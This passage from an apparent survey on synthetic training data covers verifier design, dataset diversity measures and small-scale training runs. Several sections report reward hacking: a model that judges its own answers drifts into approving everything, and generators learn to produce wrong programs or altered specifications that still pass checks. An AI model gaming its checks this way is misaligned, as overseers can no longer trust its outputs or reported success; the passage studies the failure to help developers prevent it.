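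In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and during later training on other facts they retained the ability to recognise it better than the ability to produce it. But when the researchers taught a model a new answer to replace an old one, it often accepted both as correct. A model used as a filter could therefore pass outdated text that it would no longer write itself.

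Song and colleagues found that most models could not improve themselves on fact-retrieval tasks, which seems to conflict with this. But Davidson and colleagues mainly asked models to judge answers supplied by someone else. A model's own wrong answers are probably harder for it to reject, because it already assigns them high probability.

### When the verifier learns to say yes

The situation gets worse if training also changes the verifier. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote answers and then judged them against a checklist of the prompt's requirements. Its reward was the share of requirements it judged to be met. The researchers evaluated it on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword.

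| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 0 | 73.89% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The starting model, kept unchanged | 200 | 73.83% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.02% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a separate model | 500 | 84.20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a larger separate model | 500 | 85.00% |
| Exact rules | 500 | 88.92% |

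Dash and colleagues call the failure in the second row "always-yes collapse". The model uses the same parameters to write and judge the answers, so training can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the judgements more lenient. Using an unchanged copy of the starting model as the judge avoided the collapse, but it didn't teach the student anything useful either.

The safeguards included examples with known labels, examples from the model's recent output, and a penalty for approving requirements in answers that had failed overall. They turned the loss into a gain of about three points. The runs with separate verifiers did much better, but they also lasted longer, so the table doesn't fairly measure the remaining difference.

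Checking one requirement at a time also made the verifier more accurate. When GPT-OSS-20B judged whole answers, it accepted 47.7% of the correct ones and 33.8% of the incorrect ones. When it judged single requirements, it accepted 87.3% of those that were met and 28.3% of those that weren't.

Training that rewards a model for matching the majority of its own answers can fail in a similar way. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026), this training improved reasoning at first, but eventually the reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell, and the model often ended up giving the same answer to every problem. The collapse appeared only when training used many problems, because a shared change in the model's parameters can favour one answer across all of them. In a small transformer, removing that shared change prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse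 back.

### Exact checkers, real data and better verifiers

An exact checker runs a program or checks a proof instead of estimating quality. For the property it tests, f is close to zero, so t / (t + f) is close to 1 and even a poor generator can supply useful examples. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares exact checking with a learned verifier for choosing among generated programs. With 2,048 candidates, selection by running the programs reached a true reward of 0.831 and was still improving. Selection by the learned verifier peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104, as often happens when selection over-optimises an imperfect score.

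A learned verifier can also improve if it receives new information. In an experiment from the same work, the verifier picked 32 of 512 programs each round, and the results of running them were added to its training data. Over ten rounds, the true reward of the selected programs rose from 0.154 to 0.306. With an unchanged verifier, it fell to 0.125. The experiment was small, but it shows why the limit set by a verifier needn't be permanent. In the regression example, adding these results corresponds to moving the verifier's centre closer to the truth.

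Fresh real data also limits the verifier's pull. If half the data in each round of the regression example were real, the estimate would settle at about 0.96 with the strict verifier and 0.98 with the lenient one, instead of 0.90. Strictness would then affect the final estimate as well as how fast the estimate settles, because the stricter verifier pulls harder against the real data. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, show that real data can also stabilise groups of models trained on one another's output, if the synthetic share is small enough relative to the real data.

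Exact checkers can still accept bad examples, because the property they check may differ from the one the developer wants. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. In that case,

acceptance rate = rate of correct answers + rate of accepted errors

Training can raise the acceptance rate by making the generator produce more correct outputs or more incorrect outputs that the filter accepts. For example, a program that passes all its unit tests may still fail on inputs the tests don't cover, and a generator can learn to write more programs like that.

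A proof checker verifies a program for every input, but only against the specification that someone has written. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools prove that code meets its specification. Training quickly raised the model's average reward from only 0.022. The paper cautions that the increase could come from programs that meet the intended specification or from programs that change the problem but still pass the checks against cheating. Someone therefore has to compare a sample of specifications with the original tasks.

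Exact checkers are unavailable for most prose, and even where they work perfectly, they leave the variety of the accepted data unmeasured.

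## Which checks can be made on the data before any training?

Developers can check a whole dataset for repetition and gaps before training a model on it. Scores for single examples miss these problems. The checks that need the least compute count characters and words, and those that need the most run every example through a small language model. Each check can reveal a particular fault, but a dataset that passes them all may still limit the model trained on it.

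### Openings, lengths and duplicates

The simplest check is to count how many documents begin with the same characters. Niklaus and colleagues compared the first ten characters of 10,000 maths problems from each of six generators, and also measured how many of the equations were correct. The last column of the table gives the average result, across four text formats, of students trained on each generator's data.

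| Generator | Distinct openings | Share with the commonest opening | Correct equations | Students' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 32% | 57.3% | 16.55 |
| Falcon 3 | 476 | 37% | 71.1% | 15.54 |
| Granite 3.1 | 1,627 | 12% | 61.8% | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 25% | 71.6% | 14.79 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 36% | 68.1% | 14.72 |
| Qwen 3 | 40 | 76% | 78.9% | 14.49 |

Counting distinct openings makes Qwen 3's repetition easy to spot, since three quarters of its outputs open with the word "Problem:". The count is much less useful for ranking the other generators. Falcon 3 had the second-fewest distinct openings but the second-best students, while Gemma 3 had nearly as many distinct openings as SmolLM2 and the second-worst students. The rank correlation between distinct openings and student results is 0.49, which could easily arise by chance with six generators.

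The result also depends on how much of each document counts as its opening. Almost a third of SmolLM2's outputs share their first ten characters, but no opening occurred more than three times in the researchers' smaller sample, which presumably compared longer openings. Repeating the count at several lengths is safer.

The spread of document lengths is just as easy to measure. Qwen 3's outputs ran from 100 to 2,600 tokens, a narrower range than SmolLM2's. A narrow spread can be a sign of a rigid template, but a wide one may come from failed outputs, such as SmolLM2's four-token fragments. The shortest and longest outputs are only two examples, so the range of the middle 90% is more informative.

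Near-duplicate detection compares whole documents. A common method splits each document into overlapping sequences of a few words and calculates

similarity = sequences in both documents / sequences in either document

This finds copied text. About 80% of DCLM's dataset and about 80% of FineWeb-Edu are near-duplicates, although models trained on them were good. But the method easily misses repetition in synthetic text. The problems "A disc turns at 120 rpm. How many turns in 5 minutes?" and "A wheel spins at 90 rpm. How many spins in 4 minutes?" require the same single multiplication, but they share only one of 19 three-word sequences, a similarity of 0.05. Replacing numbers and nouns with placeholders before the comparison would make their similarity much higher.

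### Topics and rare items

A developer can check coverage by labeling the topics in a synthetic dataset and in a real corpus, then comparing each topic's share of the two. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for judging synthetic tests of AI agents, lets users choose which attributes should vary, such as the city and the type of attraction in travel requests. In the same pass over the data, the developer can search for benchmark questions, since quality filters can increase the proportion of them.

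Such a comparison can reveal a gap in the data created by filtering on a quality score. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that DCLM's classifier removed too much code-related text from web data. Models trained on the filtered text did worse on code than models trained on text selected for diversity.

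Topic labels are too coarse to reveal missing facts. SYNTH would pass a check of article topics, even though most of its Wikipedia articles contributed only their opening summary. Searching for specific rare names and terms is more sensitive. Suppose a developer lists items that each occur in about ten of every million real documents, then searches a million synthetic documents of similar length. If the items were equally common in both sets, the chance of any given one being missing would be about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. Even a few missing items on a list of 1,000 would therefore be strong evidence of a gap.

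The density of specialised terms can also be a useful filter. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) defined medical-term density as the share of a document's characters that belong to medical terms. They filtered French medical web pages in different ways and trained an encoder on 20 billion tokens from each selection. An encoder learns to fill in hidden words and is used for tasks such as finding drug names in a text. The scores below combine results from seven medical tasks on a scale from 0 to 100.

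| Filter | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 15.5 |
| Educational score of at least 4 | 59.2 | 10.1 |
| Density of at least 0.1 | 78.3 | 6.2 |
| Density of at least 0.2 | 71.3 | 12.0 |
| Educational score of at least 4 and density of at least 0.1 | 81.3 | 4.0 |

Density was the better single filter, and doubling the cutoff brought no further gain. The combined filter's lead is within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues expect density to matter especially for encoders, so the result may not carry over to models that generate text. Density also counts characters rather than distinct terms, so a page that repeats one drug name can score as high as a page that covers fifty drugs.

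### When two scorers disagree

Different scorers often make different mistakes, and comparing their scores can expose some of them. Suppose that two scorers on the same scale both respond to an example's true value V. They also share an error C, such as a liking for confident prose, and each has an error of its own:

S₁ = V + C + X₁ and S₂ = V + C + X₂

The difference between the two scores is S₁ − S₂ = X₁ − X₂. The shared error cancels out, so two scorers can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Two scorers built in different ways, such as one based on similarity to reference text and one on ratings of a trait, are likely to share less error than two classifiers trained on ratings from similar language models.

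When Hugging Face rephrased web pages, the DCLM score usually rose while the educational score fell. This disagreement was a warning that at least one of the two classifiers was unreliable on the rephrased text, but it couldn't show which one. Discarding everything the classifiers disagreed on would have removed many of the tables and maths problems that trained good models.

Disagreement between scores is therefore more useful for choosing which documents to read than which to delete. To compare scores on different scales, a developer can convert them to ranks, then measure how well the ranks agree on ordinary web text and on the synthetic text. If agreement is much lower on the synthetic text, the developer can start by inspecting the documents whose ranks differ most.

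### Reading the highest-scoring examples

Lucky and systematic scoring errors accumulate at the top of the ranking, so a random sample of the whole dataset is a poor way to find them. In the invented example from earlier, one document in a thousand has a page header that raises its score by ten points. A person who reads 100 random documents has only about a 10% chance of seeing the header, while nearly all of 100 documents from the top 0.1% by score would have it.

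A developer can mix top-scoring examples with middling ones and human-written text, and give them to readers who don't know the scores. The developer can ask them to check the facts and redo the calculations rather than give an impression of quality. If the top-scoring examples have a higher error rate than the middling ones, the scorer is rewarding something harmful. If 10 of 100 examples are wrong, the true error rate probably lies between 5% and 18%. If none of the 100 are wrong, it could still be as high as 3%.

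This check can show whether the data is correct, but not how well it will train a student. SmolLM2's data had the most arithmetic errors of the six generators in the table above, and 23% of its supposed maths problems contained no digits, yet the students trained on it did best. Across the six generators, the rank correlation between correct equations and student results is −0.71. This fits the near-zero correlation that Ha Xuan and colleagues found between label correctness and student performance.

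Correctness may still matter for the skill in question. The five generators other than SmolLM2 rank in the same order by correct equations as by their students' results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But those results differ by at most 0.27 points, so the match may be a coincidence.

### The Vendi score as a count of distinct items

Two documents can be partly alike, which makes it hard to say how many different documents a dataset contains. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, solve this by borrowing a measure from ecology, where researchers calculate the effective number of species in a population. The user chooses a function that gives each pair of items a similarity, with 1 for identical items and 0 for wholly different ones. The similarities of n items form an n × n table K, and the score is

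Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. They add up to 1 and behave like the shares of separate kinds of item. Small cases show how the score works.

| Four items | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one wholly different | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
| Two different pairs of identical items | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
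| Every pair has a similarity of 0.5 | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 2.93 |
| All wholly different | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |

For large datasets, developers usually represent each document as an embedding, a list of d numbers produced by a language model, and calculate similarity from the embeddings. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of documents instead of its cube, but the score can't exceed d, no matter how many documents there are.

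The Vendi score detects heavy repetition well, but it hardly responds to the loss of rare content. Suppose that 99% of a dataset is spread evenly over 100 common topics and the remaining 1% over 1,000 rare ones, with no similarity between topics. The score is 108. If a generator drops all the rare topics, the score falls only to 100, although ten elevenths of the topics are gone. This kind of loss sets a minimum on the student's error, so the score can't replace a search for rare items.

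The choice of similarity measure also matters, because embeddings mostly capture subject and wording, which may have little to do with what a student model learns. Havrilla and colleagues note that only some measures of diversity correlate with downstream performance, and which ones do depends on the task.

### Comparing what examples teach a small model

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, based their measure, G-Vendi, on gradients. The gradient of an example shows how a small change to each of a model's parameters would affect its loss on that example. If a model with parameters θ takes a small training step on example z, its loss on another example z′ falls by an amount roughly proportional to

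∇l(z; θ) · ∇l(z′; θ)

where ∇l is the gradient of the loss. Two examples whose gradients point in the same direction therefore teach the model much the same thing, even if one is about discs and the other about wages.

To calculate G-Vendi, a developer computes each example's gradient in a small model and scales it to length 1. Jung and colleagues used a version of Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters and no extra training. A random projection then compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients, and the Vendi formula turns those similarities into a score.

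The researchers tested the measure on synthetic maths problems and on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote a pool of 1.5 million examples. They drew subsets with different levels of diversity, fine-tuned over 300 small models on them, and tested each model on seven benchmarks unlike the examples used to prompt the generator. The table gives the rank correlations with performance. The last column estimates how often the more diverse of two maths datasets trains the better student, using the same approximation as before.

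| Measure | Maths | Language inference | Chance of picking the better maths dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.899 | 0.893 | 86% |
| Variety of reasoning skills, labelled by language models | 0.812 | not tested | 81% |
| Vendi score with embeddings | 0.754 | 0.841 | 78% |
| Average dissimilarity of embeddings | 0.751 | 0.806 | 78% |
| Variety of word pairs | 0.736 | 0.664 | 77% |
| Average perplexity | −0.631 | 0.597 | 28% |

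G-Vendi did best on both tasks, although the embedding measures were not far behind. Higher perplexity predicted better results on one task and worse results on the other, so a developer couldn't know in advance whether to prefer a high or a low value.

Another experiment shows the advantage of using gradients rather than embeddings. The researchers generated one set of maths problems from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. A persona is a description of an imagined person, which mainly changes a problem's topic and wording. With 10,000 training examples, student models trained on the first set reached 55% of the performance of a model trained on the full pool, and those trained on the second reached 38%. G-Vendi correctly rated the first set higher (63 against 52), while the embedding score rated it lower (22 against 24).

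These correlations were found under favourable conditions. The competing datasets came from one generator and had equal sizes and similar quality, whereas a developer often has to choose between generators. The student models were also small. On new problems similar to the seed problems, diversity predicted performance less well, and the amount of data mattered more. The score also depends on dataset size. A subset of 50,000 examples from the first set scored 104 instead of 63, so G-Vendi scores can only be compared between samples of equal size.

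G-Vendi reportedly also works across generators and prompts. According to the *Synthetic Data Playbook* entry on Backlist, a site that lists new work, most diversity measures failed to predict data quality in 83 synthetic pretraining experiments, while G-Vendi stood out. Hugging Face kept the same number of experiments when it tested the quality scores. But the entry gives no correlation, so the claim remains unconfirmed. Niklaus and colleagues do report an embedding-based correlation of −0.29 between rigid formatting and student performance. By the same approximation, choosing the less rigid of two datasets would be right only about 60% of the time.

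*Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) uses a simpler gradient measure, which is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of gradients. Such averages hardly change once a dataset is fairly varied. For example, going from 10 equally common, unrelated kinds of example to 100 raises the average dissimilarity from 0.90 to 0.99, while the Vendi score rises from 10 to 100.

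### Ranking datasets with unlabelled real data

A varied dataset can still have little to do with the task. *SynQuE* (Chen and Zhong, 2025) therefore compares synthetic datasets with a small sample of real inputs, and tests several ways to measure the difference. The real inputs need no labels, so a hospital could use patients' questions that nobody has answered yet.

Maximum mean discrepancy uses average similarities:

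MMD² = (similarity within the real data) + (similarity within the synthetic data) − 2 × (similarity between the two)

The result is 0 if the two samples have the same distribution. Template collapse raises the second term, so the measure penalises repetition as well as irrelevance.

Proxy-A-Distance is 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell real inputs from synthetic ones. The distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 1 when it is always right. If every synthetic input contains one telltale phrase, all the candidates can score 1, and the measure then can't rank them.

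Chen and Zhong designed LENS for long inputs that are hard to turn into embeddings. A reasoning model reads samples of real and synthetic inputs and lists their similarities and differences. A second model uses the list to rate how likely each synthetic input is to be real. It rates each input four times, under different instructions, to reduce biases such as a preference for certain ratings.

The gain was clearest in translating questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. Models trained on the three top-ranked synthetic datasets averaged 38.4% accuracy, compared with 30.4% when the researchers chose datasets indiscriminately. The measures also correlated moderately to strongly with performance in sentiment analysis, image classification and web navigation. LENS did best on complex tasks such as web navigation, but no measure was best on every task, and the results were less reliable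 for synthetic images. A developer with a new task would therefore have to guess which measure to use.

Chen and Zhong justify these distances with a theorem that a model's error on real data is at most its error on the training data plus the difference between the two kinds of data. Because this is only an upper limit, a dataset with a smaller distance can still train a worse student. The distances also compare only inputs, so replacing every answer in a synthetic dataset with a wrong one would leave its ranking unchanged. A dataset that merely copied the real sample would get a nearly perfect distance.

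Pretraining poses another difficulty because it has no single target task. Maths problems and tables made from web pages worked best for Niklaus and colleagues, but they don't look like ordinary web text, so a check that measures distance from such text would score them poorly.

### Diversity as a target

Random noise can also score as highly diverse. Strings of random letters share almost no word sequences, so measuring diversity by shared words would give them a Vendi score close to the maximum. G-Vendi may not fix this, since it ignores whether an answer is right. Jung and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing all their datasets from the same pool, and Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality.

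Noise becomes a greater danger when developers select data for its diversity. Ma and colleagues' method gives each candidate document z a leverage score:

ℓ(z) = Σ zᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)

Here zᵢ measures how far the document's embedding points in direction i, σᵢ² is that direction's share of the data selected so far, and λ is a small constant. With the setting the researchers recommend, a document that points in a direction absent from the selected data scores about 100 times as high as one that points in a direction of average frequency. Such a document scores high whether it contains a rare programming language or corrupted text.

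Ma and colleagues applied the method to web pages that had already passed basic filters, and kept half of them. Their selection had a Vendi score 21% higher than a random selection. Student models with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 60 billion tokens, averaged 48.17% accuracy with the selected pages and 47.66% with random ones. The selected pages gave better results on four of the seven tests and worse results on three. A large gain in measured diversity came with only a small gain in accuracy, so diversity measures also have a proxy gap when developers optimise them.

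Selecting data for gradient diversity also helps, especially when combined with selecting for quality. In *Spokes* (2026), models pretrained on data selected for gradient diversity alone were consistently better than models pretrained on random data, and selecting for both diversity and quality gave the best results overall. To guide generation, Jung and colleagues grouped existing maths problems by gradient, generated new ones, and kept only those in sparsely filled groups. With ordinary generation, or with personas to add variety, the student model's performance soon levelled off as the dataset grew. With their method, it kept improving beyond 100,000 examples, up to about a million.

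A developer who has selected data using one diversity measure can't use the same measure to verify the result. A different measure helps only if it fails in different ways. Räisä, Van Breugel and Van Der Schaar (2025) argue that all current measures of the fidelity and diversity of generated data are flawed. They point to known faults such as sensitivity to outliers, and propose simple tests whose right answers are known in advance.

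## What can small training runs reveal, and when do they mislead?

Checks on the data alone can expose repetition and gaps, but only training shows what a student learns from a dataset. Developers use small-scale runs, with a small student or few tokens, to predict the results of large ones. A single small run compares datasets at only one scale. To find out whether a dataset will limit the student at larger scales, a developer needs a ladder, a series of runs that grow in regular steps.

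### Building a ladder

Suppose a developer is considering a filtered synthetic dataset for a large run. At each step of the ladder, identical students train on equal numbers of tokens from three sources:

- the candidate dataset, with the mix-in data that the large run would use
- the best real text available
- a random selection from the pool that the filter chose from, with the same mix-in data

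Comparing the synthetic data with real text shows whether it is worth using at all. Comparing the filtered synthetic data with a random selection of it shows what the filter adds, which is otherwise easy to confuse with the benefit of the synthetic text itself.

Each step might use four times as many tokens as the last. Some runs should use a larger student, since the best data can depend on the student's size. Others should repeat an earlier run with a new random seed, which changes the student's starting parameters and the order of its data. The spread between seeds shows how much of a difference in results could be due to chance. The tests are the same for every student and include loss on human-written text from several sources and tasks in formats that the synthetic data doesn't imitate.

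A small sample can hide repetition. If every document in a dataset has four near-identical copies and the developer draws 1% of the documents at random, about 96% of the sampled documents will have no copy in the sample (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96). A student trained on that sample gets little repetition, even though training on the full dataset would give it five near-identical versions of every document. Sampling whole groups of near-duplicates would preserve the repetition.

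The number of passes through the data matters too. If the large run would repeat a strictly filtered dataset many times, the small runs should do the same with a smaller sample, as in the experiments by Mohri and colleagues.

### How often small runs pick the right dataset

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested in *DataDecide* how well results from small students predict the best data for larger ones. They trained students of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections, with three seeds. Each full training run used 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens for the largest students. They measured success by decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that rank in the same order with the small students as with the largest ones.

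Ranking datasets by the average score of 150-million-parameter students on ten multiple-choice tests ordered about 80% of the 300 pairs correctly. Training one of these students takes about 2% of the computation needed to train a 1-billion-parameter student. Choosing by the most predictive quality score in Hugging Face's experiments would identify the better of two rephrased datasets about 72% of the time, but those datasets were different and possibly harder to rank.

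Some of the remaining 20% of errors probably matter little. For some datasets, repeated runs of the largest students had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, so a wrong order may often mean that two datasets were about equally good. Other errors may come from curves that cross between the small size and the large one. Magnusson and colleagues saw frequent crossings in the measured trends but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

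Curves fitted to results at several sizes can in principle predict whether a ranking will reverse at a larger size, which a ranking at one size can't. Yet none of the eight curve-fitting methods the researchers tried led to better decisions than a single-size ranking with the same computing power. Using a ladder of runs at different sizes therefore takes more care than fitting a standard formula to whatever runs exist.

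The 80% figure may be too optimistic for synthetic data. The 25 collections were mostly web text and other human writing, and none was mainly synthetic. The largest models were also trained on only 100 billion tokens, so the figure does not count wrong predictions caused by a performance ceiling that appears after a trillion tokens.

### How one setting can reverse a ranking

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM's dataset and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. Which dataset gave the better loss and benchmark results depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the student's parameters. DCLM's version did better on both measures at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher rate.

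A single training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the change in held-out loss is approximately

change = −aη + bη²

Here, *a* measures how well the training data points the student towards lower held-out loss, and *b* measures the harm from overshooting. Both depend on the data. For example, suppose one invented dataset has *a* = 1.0 and *b* = 4, and another has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 2. The first lowers the loss more at η = 0.05 (by 0.040 against 0.035), but the second lowers it more at η = 0.15 (by 0.075 against 0.060).

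Researchers often use the same training settings for every dataset to make the comparison fair. Wang and colleagues object that developers tune a large run's settings to the data they have chosen, so the relevant comparison is between each dataset's best results. They tested this on 23 datasets, using small models of 70 to 125 million parameters and larger models of up to 1 billion parameters that they tuned separately for each dataset.

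With standard learning rates, the small models' rankings of datasets correlated below 0.75 with those of a tuned larger model. With much lower rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. By the approximation used earlier for quality scores, this increase raises the chance of picking the better of two datasets from about 78% to 88%. The researchers recommend rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which require no extra compute.

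Training with a very low learning rate is a good way to screen many candidates, but it is probably a weaker test for a ceiling. The first term dominates at such a low rate, so the ranking mostly reflects how similar the training data is to the held-out text. The student also learns slowly and may never learn everything it could from a repetitive dataset. Wang and colleagues' main experiments used about 20 tokens per parameter and a single pass through the data. Their datasets came from existing text collections rather than a generator.

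The alternative is to tune every small run, which takes more effort than developers might expect. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried random combinations of training settings. For students with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% for students with 134 million. The scaling curve was invisible with 4 combinations per size, rough with 64, and accurate only with 256.

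Such a search is practical because small students take little compute to train. When the data grows in proportion to the student, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. But the researchers searched with one fixed dataset, and a developer comparing three datasets would need a separate search for each.

### Noisy tests and irregular trends

A test is useful for small runs only if it separates datasets by more than its random variation. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, express this as a ratio:

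signal-to-noise ratio = (largest score difference between students) / (standard deviation of one student's scores late in training)

The ratio compares the largest score difference between students trained on different datasets with how much a single student's score varies between its last few saved versions. Both are first divided by the average score. If the students differ by up to 4 points and the single student's score varies by 1 point, the ratio is about 4. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy.

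Averaging a student's last few saved versions reduces the noise without further training. It raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3% when students with 60 million parameters were used to predict the ranking of students with 1 billion parameters.

Changing the measure helps more. Many small students can't solve a single hard problem, so their accuracy doesn't show which of them is better. Bits per byte measures how unlikely the correct answer is under the student model, divided by the answer's length, and it changes even when the student would still answer wrongly. The table shows decision accuracy when the results of 150-million-parameter students are used to predict the order of 1-billion-parameter students.

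| Benchmark | Usual measure | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| HumanEval | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| Average of 30 benchmarks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The gains on mathematics look better than they are. Heineman and colleagues' definition uses the same measure for small and large students, so the last column shows how well small students' results predict the large students' bits per byte, rather than the share of problems the large students solve. Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict the large students' accuracy. They found that a likelihood measure made two programming benchmarks predictable, but predictions for two mathematics benchmarks stayed close to chance.

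Measuring bits per byte reduces noise, but synthetic data can still lower a student model's bits per byte on a test by matching the test's format.

Even with a precise measure, performance on a task may not follow a smooth trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, performance fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend. The same task could also behave differently in two studies. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had an irregular trend in one study and a clean trend in another.

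Loss on held-out text is smoother, but the choice of text can change which training data looks better. The same researchers compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, by relating their loss to their performance on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. RedPajama appeared to be the better training data when they measured loss on C4, but C4 appeared better when they measured loss on computer code.

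*Small-Scale Experiments* raises a related objection to using loss for this purpose. Models trained on the same data with equal loss have similar abilities, even if their designs differ, but this no longer holds when the data changes. The paper therefore recommends its methods for comparing model designs and regards small runs as a limited guide to choosing data. A developer comparing datasets still has to use small runs, but can require the results to agree across several held-out texts and several dissimilar tasks.

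### When the curves cross

An invented example shows how a ladder can reveal a ceiling. With D in billions of tokens, suppose that loss on held-out human text follows

synthetic data: L(D) = 2.60 + 0.90·D^(−0.5)

real data: L(D) = 2.30 + 1.40·D^(−0.3)

| Billions of tokens | Synthetic data | Real data | Lead of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.70 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3.05 | 3.22 | 0.17 |
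| 16 | 2.83 | 2.91 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 2.71 | 2.70 | −0.01 |
| 256 | 2.66 | 2.57 | −0.09 |

The synthetic data does better at 1, 4 and 16 billion tokens. The curves cross near 55 billion, and by 256 billion the real data is clearly better. Even without fitting a curve, a developer could take warning from the first three runs, in which the synthetic data's lead shrinks by more than half.

Three runs are also enough to estimate each floor. When the amount of data grows by a fixed factor, here four, each drop in loss is a fixed fraction r of the one before. For losses L₁, L₂ and L₃,

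r = (L₂ − L₃) / (L₁ − L₂)

The drops still to come are r, r², r³ and so on times the last one. Adding them all up and subtracting them from L₃ gives

floor = L₃ − (L₂ − L₃)·r / (1 − r)

For the synthetic data, the drops are 0.45 and 0.225, so r is 0.5. The later drops add up to another 0.225, so the floor is 2.825 − 0.225 = 2.60. For the real data, r is 0.66 and the later drops add up to 0.61, so the floor is 2.30.

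These estimates are exact because the losses are exact. If L₃ is 0.01 too high by chance, the estimated floor rises by about 0.04 for the synthetic data and 0.08 for the real data. A small error in L₃ produces an error roughly 1/(1 − r)² times as large in the floor, so the floor is least certain for data from which the student is still learning steadily.

If every run has an independent random error of 0.01, the estimated difference between the two floors has a standard error of about 0.16, while the true difference is 0.30. Training with four seeds at each step halves the standard error and uses 84 billion tokens per dataset. Single runs at 1, 8 and 64 billion tokens are about as precise and use 73 billion. They also reach the point where the curves cross, so the developer relies less on the formula.

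The estimate also fails if the curve changes shape later. In the earlier example from *A Tale of Tails*, the generator covered only the 10,000 most common items, so the student's error could never fall below 0.77%. Applying the formula to the errors at 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million examples gives a floor of only about 0.2%, because the student was still learning common items and the missing ones had little effect on its error. The errors at 100,000, 1 million and 10 million examples give about 0.7%. If the formula held, r would stay constant, but it falls from 0.44 in the first estimate to 0.23 in the second. A fourth run therefore helps check the estimate from the other three.

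Real experiments have the same difficulty. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that curves fitted to different samples of runs agreed well near the measured sizes but implied very different floors. When the researchers compared two transformer designs, the one that was ahead kept its lead if they assumed a shared floor, but the other eventually overtook it if each design had its own. A developer testing for a ceiling can't assume a shared floor, because the test is meant to detect a difference in floors. Predicting the losses at the planned length of training is safer than comparing floors that neither student will reach.

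### Why the best filter depends on the budget

Strict filters tend to do better in small runs, which need so little text that they can use the highest-scoring documents alone without running out. A long run must either repeat those documents or include lower-scoring ones.

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues criticise developers for choosing quality cutoffs without considering their computing budget. They estimate a separate scaling law for each band of quality, then combine the laws to predict how well a model would perform if trained on a mixture of bands. A developer can then choose the cutoff with the best predicted result for their budget. In their experiments, which used models that connect images and text, looser filters worked better for larger budgets.

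Nemotron-CC, a web dataset that NVIDIA built for long training runs, shows the tradeoff in language models. Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, with 73% of the tokens coming from the dataset under test. The table gives each model's average score on ten benchmarks. The last column divides 15 trillion tokens by the amount of distinct text in the dataset, which gives the number of times a 15-trillion-token run would go through that text if it used nothing else.

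| Dataset | Distinct text, trillions of tokens | Average after 1 trillion tokens | Passes in a run of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 | 53.2 | 75 |
| DCLM | 1.0 | 57.0 | 15 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1.1 | 60.1 | 14 |
| Nemotron-CC, all | 6.3 | 57.8 | 2.4 |

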